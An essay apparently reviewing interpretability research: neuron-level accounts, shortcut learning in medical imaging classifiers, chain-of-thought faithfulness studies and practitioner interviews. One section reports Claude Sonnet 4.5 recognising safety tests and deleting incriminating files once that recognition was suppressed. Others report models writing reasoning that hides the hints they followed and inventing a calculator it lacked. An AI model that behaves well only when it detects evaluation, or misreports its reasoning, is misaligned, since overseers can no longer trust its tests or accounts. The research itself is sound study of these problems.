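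Anthropic published related results in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active for both a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and the author of a Gospel, and it added "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, which doesn't rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts on different occasions. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

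Readable neurons would not by themselves give a readable account of a whole model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Readable neurons would not make the account unique either, because Méloux and colleagues found thousands of readings even when they assigned each logic gate to a single neuron.

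### What to rely on when accounts disagree

Several accounts can be true if they describe a model at different levels. "The missed payment lowered the score" and "these 40 neurons passed on the missed-payment signal" can both be correct, though a loan officer may need only the first and an engineer only the second. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team now also studies models at different levels of abstraction. Distinguishing levels answers only part of the challenge from Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared accounts with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification.

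Even then, rival accounts have to fit the results of experiments already run. If they predict different results for a new intervention, researchers can test it, as with the swap that separated the two readings of h and k. If they predict the same result for every possible intervention, as the two descriptions of Makelov's network do, choosing between them is a matter of convenience. The critics are right that such a choice needs a justification other than causal evidence, but a wrong prediction can still refute either account.

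A practitioner who acts on "the mechanism" may miss a backup that produces the same behavior. Suppose the network with two copying units decides loans, x is the missed-payment flag and an output of 1 means refusal. One auditor names a as the mechanism and another names b. If the bank removes either unit alone, the network will still refuse people because of the flag. Testing combinations of parts would reveal this, but 100 parts have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. It is much easier to change the flag in the file and rerun the model, which tests every route from the flag to the output at once.

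That shortcut isn't available for a hidden goal, because no entry in the input corresponds to it. Investigators have to work with accounts of the model's internal activity instead. They should prefer accounts that have correctly predicted the results of many different interventions, including ones that disable several parts at once.

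## Whether good test results can hide bad causes

Changing one entry and rerunning a model helps only someone who knows which entry to change. People who don't suspect a fault usually judge the model by its test results, but a model can get good results for a bad reason. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has no real connection to the task.

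### The hospital tag

Two hypothetical classifiers detect a lung disease in chest scans. At the hospital that supplied the training data, a specialist clinic puts a small tag in the corner of its scans. The tag appears on 95% of scans with the disease and 5% of scans without it. One classifier uses only the tag, while the other uses only the lungs and correctly classifies 95% of scans from any hospital. At other hospitals, the tag is equally common on scans with and without the disease.

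| Test | Correct, tag reader | Correct, lung reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scans from the home hospital | 950 | 950 |
| 1,000 scans from elsewhere | 500 | 950 |
| The 50 home scans where tag and disease disagree | 0 | 47 or 48 |
| 1,000 home scans, with tags reassigned by coin toss | 500 | 950 |

Accuracy on home scans can't distinguish the two classifiers, however many scans we test. Testing them on 20 scans from elsewhere would almost certainly be enough. The tag reader should get about 10 of them right and the lung reader about 19. If we accept any classifier that gets at least 16 right, we have about a 0.6% chance of accepting the tag reader and about a 0.3% chance of rejecting the lung reader.

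The last two tests need no outside data, but someone has to think of the tag first. Reassigning the tags measures what Binkyte and colleagues call interventional accuracy, which is accuracy after a change to the process that produces the data. The tag reader's ordinary accuracy is 95% where it was trained, and its interventional accuracy is 50%. Training normally rewards only ordinary accuracy, so it doesn't favor a model that uses the lungs over one that reads the tag.

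### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported models that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models in the same way and examined what the models had learned. The COVID-negative X-rays came from one American hospital's collection of 112,120 images, and the 408 COVID-positive X-rays came from websites and figures in scientific papers. Each label therefore had its own source, as with the photos used for the face classifier.

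The models did very well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because all the images came from one region. These models also did well on X-rays from their own sources and badly on X-rays from the others.

Simpler models generalised no better, so the drop does not seem to be due to the models' complexity. The drop also remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only the X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so it probably did not arise because many of the Spanish patients had no visible signs for a model to detect.

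Some saliency maps suggested that the models were using the lungs, but many highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test whether the letters mattered, the team swapped them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. This multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the patient without the disease by about a million. When the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, only four raised the odds more.

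Even the test on Spanish X-rays may have overstated how well the models detect COVID-19. In both collections, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative X-rays. Neural networks can also tell a patient's sex from X-rays taken at a new hospital, so if more men than women have the disease in both places, a model can use sex to get some answers right in each. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of COVID-19, and warn that testing at other hospitals may not be enough to expose a shortcut.

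According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models. Changing a model's design made little difference, while better data made a large one. The researchers recommend that every participating hospital supply X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19, so that a model can't use the hospital to guess the diagnosis.

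### Shortcuts in newer medical models

More data does not necessarily help, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes, and neither do larger models. Many developers now start from a foundation model, which has been trained on a huge collection of images, and train a small classifier on top of it. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) argues that this does not solve the problem. If the foundation model can detect a cue that correlates with the disease, nothing in training discourages the classifier from using it.

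In a well-known example, some models meant to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) have learned to look for the chest drain that doctors often use to treat it. Suppose that 80 of the 100 patients with a collapsed lung in a test set already have a drain. A model that detects only drains will find 80% of the cases, which may look respectable, but it will miss all 20 untreated patients. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists other shortcuts, including image resolution and demographic attributes that correlate with a disease.

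People can also suspect a shortcut that the model does not use. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model may carry information about the hospital without relying on it, as with the idle unit that a probe could read perfectly. The review cites an experiment in which Zhang removed information about the hospital from the features of a foundation model for tissue slides. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, close to chance, but the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the diagnoses had depended very little on what Zhang removed.

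Developers can look for shortcuts in data before they train a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each detect one suspicious property, such as the sharpness of the image. If one of these detectives can separate X-rays with COVID-19 from those without, the data contains that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A detective for sharpness would not detect a hospital tag, so this approach again depends on someone suspecting the right shortcut.

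### Would an explanation have revealed the tag?

DeGrave and colleagues argue that hospitals should require explanations before using a model. Their own saliency maps highlighted the letters on the X-rays. But the researchers already knew from the Spanish X-rays that something was wrong, and they confirmed the cause by swapping the letters.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied people without that advance warning. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To create such models, they added a signal (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to all the training images of one class. They then added the same signal to images that the model had put in other classes. If the model now put more than 85% of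 these in the signal's class, they counted it as relying on the signal. They counted a model as sound if fewer than 10% of the images switched to that class, whichever signal they added.

Saliency maps usually highlighted a tag when the image had one, even for models that ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each map resembled one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. On pictures of dogs, the simplest gradient method scored 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that did not. Three other methods scored higher for the model that relied on the tag, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. The differences were larger on X-rays of hands. When the shortcut was a blurred background, no method reliably revealed it, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

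They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three tools:

- SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over slightly altered copies of an image.
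- TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, matters to a class.
- A list of the training images that most influenced the prediction.

| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
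| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools was effective for people who had not been warned. This is slightly harsh, because those who used SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the shortcut model a point below the sound one. But a rating of 3 is neutral and is unlikely to stop anyone from using a model. Only the group with both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Doctors looking at X-rays might do better or worse than these participants did with dogs.

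*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some post hoc tools may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. The two papers need not conflict, because explanations of a faulty model may differ measurably from explanations of a sound one even if an engineer who has only the faulty model sees nothing unusual.

The tag reader in our example would be easy to detect. If the engineer ran LIME on a scan with a tag, it would show that covering the tag changes the answer and covering the lungs does not. Real models are harder to judge because they tend to combine shortcuts with signs of disease, as the COVID-19 models seem to have done.

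### When the model recognises the test

Language models can respond to accidental signs that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports a test of 100 invented scenarios, each giving the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but it remarked in more than 80% of them that the situation looked like a test.

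To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, researchers chose 14 patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent ideas such as fiction, simulation or testing, then suppressed them one at a time and reran the scenarios. The model mentioned tests less often in every case. For most patterns, its rate of misbehaviour stayed at 0% or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Suppressing ten random patterns produced no misbehaviour, so the increases were probably not just the result of disturbing the model by that amount.

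In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When a pattern related to testing was suppressed, the model finished its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model can recognise a test, and behave better because of it, without saying so.

Google DeepMind takes the result to mean that the tests measured the model's ability to recognise them rather than its alignment. Anthropic says only that the good behaviour depended partly on recognition, and the other results support this more cautious reading. In a test about sabotaging research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* also points out that the results do not suggest a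 secretly misaligned model. Anthropic could not rule out that some of the suppressed patterns also carried traces of ethical behaviour, or that suppressing them made the model reason less well.

By the 3/n rule, 100 runs without a failure imply a failure rate below about 3%, but only if the test runs are a fair sample of the situations the model will face. They are not if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The 8–9% figure is not an estimate of misbehaviour in real use either, because it comes from an altered model and from the patterns that had the largest effect.

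Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 independently, also could not rule out that the model's rates of deception were low partly because it recognised the tests. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Willison, Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. That model had also often recognised the tests, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations.

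### Asking the same thing again

An average can also hide how a model's errors are distributed. Consider 100 groups of four similar questions, and two models that each get 12 of the 400 questions wrong. Both are 97% accurate. If the first model's errors fall in 12 different groups, it gets every question right in 88 groups. If the second model's errors fall in only three groups, it gets every question right in 97 groups. The second model is more consistent, and its failures are easier to avoid once someone has found them.

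Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the models answered each one several times. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a group counted only if they got every variant right on every repeat. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

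These figures show that a model may be able to do a task and still not do it reliably. If it solves one variant and fails the next, chance or something that should not matter has affected its answer. A tester can discover the inconsistency without looking inside the model, but will not necessarily learn what caused it. The figures don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one leading model had got wrong.

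Consistent answers don't guarantee a good cause either. A model that reads the tag on a scan would give the same answer to the same scan every time, and would fail only on variants that changed the tag.

### What wider testing can catch

A defender of computational reliabilism can accept all this evidence and reply that the home hospital's tests were too narrow. Durán defines reliability over an appropriate range of cases, so by his definition the tag reader was never reliable. On this view, the remedy is to test the model more widely, not to inspect it. Afroogh and colleagues similarly propose that qualified experts certify a model by checking its outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, without claiming to explain what happens inside it.

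Testing the model on twenty scans from elsewhere would expose the fault even if nobody had ever noticed the tags, because many things change at once between hospitals. Explanation tools did worst in this situation, when people had no idea what to look for. Wider testing would also expose the drain detector's fault, as long as the testers included enough untreated patients, and Kelly and colleagues used it to find inconsistent answers.

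Testing at several sites is less likely to expose a shortcut that holds at all of them. Suppose that at every hospital, men make up 60% of patients with a disease and 40% of those without it. A model that guesses from sex alone will be right 60% of the time everywhere. A reliabilist could call sex a good cue because it works everywhere, but it doesn't measure anything in the patient's lungs, and it will stop working if the disease starts to affect men and women equally. Testing men and women separately would expose the model, since it gives every man the same answer, but again someone has to think of doing so.

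Grote considers three ways to deal with opacity in medicine: post hoc explanation, reliabilism, and models that are interpretable by design. Grote finds the last most promising. If a model used a short list of named inputs, a doctor could see at once that a hospital tag was among them. This is harder with a model that takes whole images as input, because the tag is just another group of pixels.

Wider testing helps least when a model recognises tests, because more tests of the same kind will give the same reassuring result. A company can monitor real use instead, but it may learn of a serious failure only after it has caused harm. The company can also try to make its tests more realistic, which Google DeepMind expects to be very difficult in the long term. Suppressing the recognition requires access to the model's internal activity, though Anthropic's researchers managed it while only partly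 understanding how the model recognises a test.

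## Whether a model's written reasoning explains or justifies its answer

Many language models produce long written reasoning before they answer, and practitioners often take this text as an explanation of the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning and estimated that about a quarter presented it as a way to interpret a model.

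Suppose a bank asks a language model about our applicant, and it writes: "The file shows a missed payment. Missed payments often come before a default, so the bank should refuse." This text could be related to the refusal in several ways:

- *It causes the answer*: if we changed the text, the model would give a different answer.
- *It reports the cause*: the missed payment really did lead the model to recommend refusal.
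- *It only argues for the answer*: the missed payment is a reason to refuse, but something else, such as the postcode, produced the recommendation.

A model's written reasoning can cause its answer without reporting what led to it. For example, the applicant's postcode might make the model write about the missed payment, and that sentence might then make it recommend refusal, even though the text never mentions the postcode. If someone asks the model for its reasons after it has answered, its reply may correctly report a cause of the answer, but the reply itself had no effect on that answer.

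### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether the text reports a cause by adding a cause of their own:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023. As Barez and colleagues recount, they arranged the prompts so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the answer in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

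In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

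Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and several kinds of hint. Text hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict it. The type of hint mattered too:

| Hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
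|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on how researchers judge the text. The figures above come from asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which began by searching for key phrases, gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. Presumably the reasoning often mentioned the professor without treating the professor's opinion as decisive.

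How often a model acknowledges hints also depends on which hints are used. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of hints in Anthropic's study but 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit ones. Barez and colleagues cite 59% for R1, from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). That study found 7% for DeepSeek-V3 and concluded that models trained to reason acknowledge hints much more often than other models.

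Some answers may also have changed by chance. When Young moved the target option to the top of the list without adding any text in its favour, about 3% of answers switched to it, compared with about 11% with the hint about an earlier conversation. If something other than the hint caused a switch, the hint was not an influence that the model's written reasoning should have mentioned.

People who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the final answer about 28.6%. Young suggests that models suppress this information, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

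### When the text leaves out the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a model's written reasoning can leave out a planted hint and still be faithful. A model computes many things in parallel, so any readable account of its computation has to be selective. They argue that the planted-hint test wrongly classifies incomplete accounts as false.

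One of their experiments sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one text mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one small model, though it stayed below 50% for two others. They take the increase as evidence that single texts were incomplete. But a model that mentions the professor at random in 13% of its texts would do so at least once in 16 attempts with probability

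1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were random, they would have grown similarly for other hints, but mentions of those hints hardly rose. The rise would be just as small if the model almost never mentioned those hints. In any case, a practitioner usually reads one text, not 16.

Their better evidence comes from combining questions and reasoning from different runs. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer. The direct effect of the hint is

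p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning),

and the effect that passes through the text is

p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning),

where the new reasoning is what the model wrote when it saw the hint. Suppose p is 10% with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 40% with only the hint, and 35% with only the new reasoning. The hint adds 30 percentage points directly, and the text it led to adds 25.

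In all three small models, the new reasoning made the hinted answer more likely even though it did not mention the professor. The professor's opinion shaped the text, which in turn shaped the answer, but an auditor who read the text to find out where the answer came from would not learn about the professor.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

To find out whether the text causes the answer, researchers change the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a large language model on eight multiple-choice tests, using 100 samples of reasoning for each question. They made four kinds of change:

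- *Cutting*: they stopped the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- *Adding a mistake*: they put an error in one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- *Filler*: they replaced the reasoning with dots, to see whether extra computing time was enough to improve the answers.
- *Rewording*: they paraphrased the reasoning, to see whether the model relied on details of wording that readers would miss.

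In one example, the written reasoning clearly affected the model's answer. The question stated that 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the percentages and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

The model's written reasoning changed fewer than 10% of its answers on three science tests, but more than 60% on algebra problems. Without the reasoning, the model already got 82–96% of the science questions right, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. On a logic test, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so answers can depend on the reasoning even when it barely helps. Filler text did not improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made little difference.

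The result also depends on how the reasoning is edited. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that inserting a wrong value changed answers more than cutting off the end of the reasoning, because models often copied the wrong value. Copying shows that the written reasoning can affect a model's answer, but not that the model used that reasoning to reach its original answer.

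Written reasoning that fails the planted-hint test can pass an editing test. Zaman and Srivastava replaced reasoning that left out a hint with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of their settings, and 60% in one. Their automated judge found only 31% of the mentions of hints, but the results held when they kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that even tests whose correct verdict is known remain tied to particular tasks.

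In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning short in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mostly required recall, the models could often give their final answer near the start of the reasoning, long before another model could identify it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, early answers were close to chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The difference between the two kinds of question was larger for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS, which could still give its answer on the harder questions before the text revealed it.

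### Which steps matter

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps. They stopped the reasoning after each step, let the model finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is

share after the step − share before the step.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup. That remark changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The second remark exposed a wrong sign and raised the share from about 52% to 94%. A reader could easily have thought the two remarks equally important.

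The main experiments used small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. For the smallest model, with its long reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the share by more than 10 percentage points, but responses to the hardest problems almost always contained at least one such step. Other language models were poor at finding these steps from the text. Even models trained for the task reached only 10–20% of the attainable score on responses that ended in a correct answer.

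The other 98% of steps may still have been useful, because the model could write new reasoning in each of the 50 continuations. A student who always gets long division right on paper would score 100% before and after every line, even if they could not do the sum without paper. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be logically necessary and still score zero.

They also used their measure to test the effect of a planted hint. Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 moral dilemmas with and without a suggestion that the person was not in the wrong. A step that clearly changed the likely verdict appeared in 58% of responses without the suggestion and only 15% of responses with it. The suggestion had usually settled the verdict before the reasoning began, so the written reasoning might have had little effect on the verdict even when it mentioned the suggestion.

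### The sum of 36 and 59

In these tests, researchers infer causes from changes in the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku found the capital of Texas, compared the model's account with activity inside it. The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

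The researchers instead traced two paths. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ended in 5. Together these gave 95, and the researchers found no sign of carrying a 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

The model's account is a sound argument that 36 + 59 is 95, and anyone can check it. But the model gave this account after the answer, so the account could not have caused the answer, and it did not correctly report what did.

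Lindsey and colleagues also traced reasoning that came before an answer. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it did work from the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. In a third case, the user said that five times this cosine should equal 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to 0.8 and presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the reasoning changed to match.

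These hand-picked examples establish that a text can misreport a model's method, but not how often this happens.

### Does hard reasoning have to happen in the text?

Defenders of written reasoning can point out that a model does only limited computation per token, and that it could recompute anything it carries forward from the text so far. When a problem needs more computation than this, the model has to write down intermediate results, so the text must carry part of the computation. Du and colleagues cite a finding by Emmons and colleagues that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to succeed.

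In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) accept that a model's written reasoning carries the computation but deny that this makes it an explanation. They compare the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person needs the board, but may do several calculations between words and may write in a private code.

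Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the ones before it:

42 = 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1.

The program needs the earlier numbers to reach 42, but the list does not include the rule. Another program might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead a reader who took the numbers literally.

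Levy and colleagues find it odd to call the first list an explanation of 42. By an interventionist standard, though, it is part of one. The list identifies something that made a difference, since changing the 14 to 15 would make the program produce 44, but it omits the rule.

The written reasoning could be a private code, which is a more serious problem. Lanham and colleagues' rewording test is evidence against such a code in the model they studied. But Barez and colleagues cite research in which models trained on random or corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning, so a text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean.

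Barez and colleagues say that reasoning offered as an explanation should affect the answer, be sound, and disclose all the relevant causes. They describe a model that calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 without acknowledging the change. Following its written steps would have led to a different answer. They don't require the text to match every internal operation, and they accept that reasoning that affects the answer gives partial transparency.

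The argument from difficulty convincingly shows that if a model can't solve a problem without written reasoning, that reasoning is part of the cause of its answer. The reasoning may still leave out other causes, including a hint, so practitioners can't treat a factor's absence from the text as evidence that it played no part.

### How people misreport their own causes

People also leave causes out of their explanations. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, reports a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. Nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The models in Turpin's study likewise favoured a position and gave other reasons for their answers.

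Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain themselves using common ideas about what causes such behaviour, rather than by observing their own thinking. Claude's description of carrying the 1 fits this pattern. The likeness suggests that fluent, sincere-sounding reasons are weak evidence of causes in both people and models, though it doesn't show that the two produce their accounts in the same way.

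### What a sound argument is worth

If a model guesses a theorem and then writes a valid proof, the proof justifies believing the theorem, even though it played no part in the guess. Barez and colleagues describe a similar argument about medicine from people who think written reasoning can be useful without being faithful. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then defend it with textbook knowledge, which can still help a doctor check the diagnosis.

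How much an argument helps depends on how often wrong answers come with arguments that pass the check. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right, and a reader accepts 95% of the arguments for right answers and 90% of those for wrong ones. The probability that an answer is right, given that the reader accepts the argument, is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81,

so reading the argument has added almost nothing. If a proof checker accepts 95% of the arguments for right answers but only 1% of those for wrong ones, the figure is about 99.7%.

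The planted-hint tests suggest that casual readers may be closer to the first case, because models wrote plausible defences of wrong answers. Readers can do better by checking individual steps. For example, the invented cosine looks reasonable, but a calculator set to radians gives about 0.755, and five times that is less than 4.

The argument for refusing our applicant is harder to check than a proof. The bank can confirm the missed payment and look up how often such borrowers default, but this is only evidence that default is more likely. If the postcode changed the model's recommendation, the missed payment may still be a fair reason to refuse this applicant, but it won't help the bank predict what the model will recommend for the next applicant with a missed payment and a different postcode.

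## What practitioners ask for and how explanations change their decisions

Many of the arguments so far depend on what practitioners do with explanations. Researchers have studied this by interviewing practitioners, watching them work, and running experiments on their decisions. The interviews mostly concern "interpretability" or "explainability" in general, so we can often tell whether a causal explanation or a correlational justification would meet a request, but not whether the person had either in mind.

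Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people, 17 of them data scientists or machine-learning engineers, at 20 companies. They divide the people involved with a model into builders, consumers who use its outputs, and "breakers", such as doctors, product managers and auditors, who know enough about the subject or the law to find the model's faults. One person can have several roles.

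### Finding faults and checking models

Builders ask causal questions most clearly when something goes wrong. One lead data scientist said they could not tell whether a fault lay in the model or the surrounding software, after a colleague had said to reuse the old settings. Several others also had to look beyond the model for a cause, and a data engineer at a bank said it could take days just to see the results of a check. These people would need a tool that explains more than the model.

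Builders had mixed feelings about the common tools. A principal data scientist in finance got very different results from LIME on each run. SHAP was consistent, but the data scientist would not call it good enough.

The same builders also check models without tracing the causes of their outputs. They agree with doctors or business analysts on test cases, decide what the model should do in each, and check whether it does. A physician who worked on a model that predicts deaths cared less about overall accuracy than about avoiding "catastrophic misclassification", such as missing a critically ill patient. In regulated industries, some builders and auditors write a paper before the model exists, explaining what each input means and why using it should not break the law. This paper justifies the design, but it can't describe the cause of any output because the model hasn't produced any yet.

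For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Three said that explanations help developers to debug. Some preferred to give people outside the technical team evidence of performance. An AI safety expert in the car industry thought that a system's inner workings would overwhelm its users, and suggested giving them understandable measures of robustness and accuracy. A data scientist working on public policy also used tests and performance figures to explain a model to laypeople. Both approaches are correlational justifications, although neither practitioner used the term.

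### Persuading colleagues and answering customers

Many of Hong and colleagues' interviewees said that persuading others to trust a model often came before their other reasons for interpreting it. The data scientist who distrusted LIME had spent years giving plots and other information to legal and compliance staff. As those colleagues came to trust the team, they let it choose models more freely and asked for less monitoring. Some participants suggested that including any explanation at all reassured people because it looked like due diligence. A plausible explanation can reassure people whether or not it is faithful, which is worrying if it leads to less monitoring.

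The head of AI at a bank said that its representatives must be able to justify a loan refusal to the customer. The representatives also want to grant more loans, so they look for ways to turn a refusal into an approval. The customer might accept either a cause or a good reason. But the representative needs to know which change to the application would change the model's output, and the outcomes of 50 similar borrowers can't show that.

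One head of machine learning addressed users' concerns with a guarantee about the whole model. Her team constrained it so that a higher grade average or law-school admission test score could never lower an applicant's result. This guarantee is a causal claim about the model, and it can reassure every applicant without explaining any single decision. A designer on another team wanted to query a model about both how it would behave in a new situation and how it had behaved in past ones.

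A senior data scientist in healthcare reported that doctors had little use for a list of the ten most important inputs and wanted the model to cover the five things they always look at. Doctors would also prefer to know which aspects of a patient they could change. But changing an input can change the model's risk score without changing the patient's risk.

The physician with the mortality model had hesitated to show explanations to clinicians because he worried that they might mistake a highlighted sign for a cause of the outcome. He stopped worrying when he decided they understood that bringing down a fast heart rate does not cure the disease behind it. This is the clearest statement in the interviews of the difference between causes in the model and causes in the world, but it is one doctor's untested impression of his colleagues.

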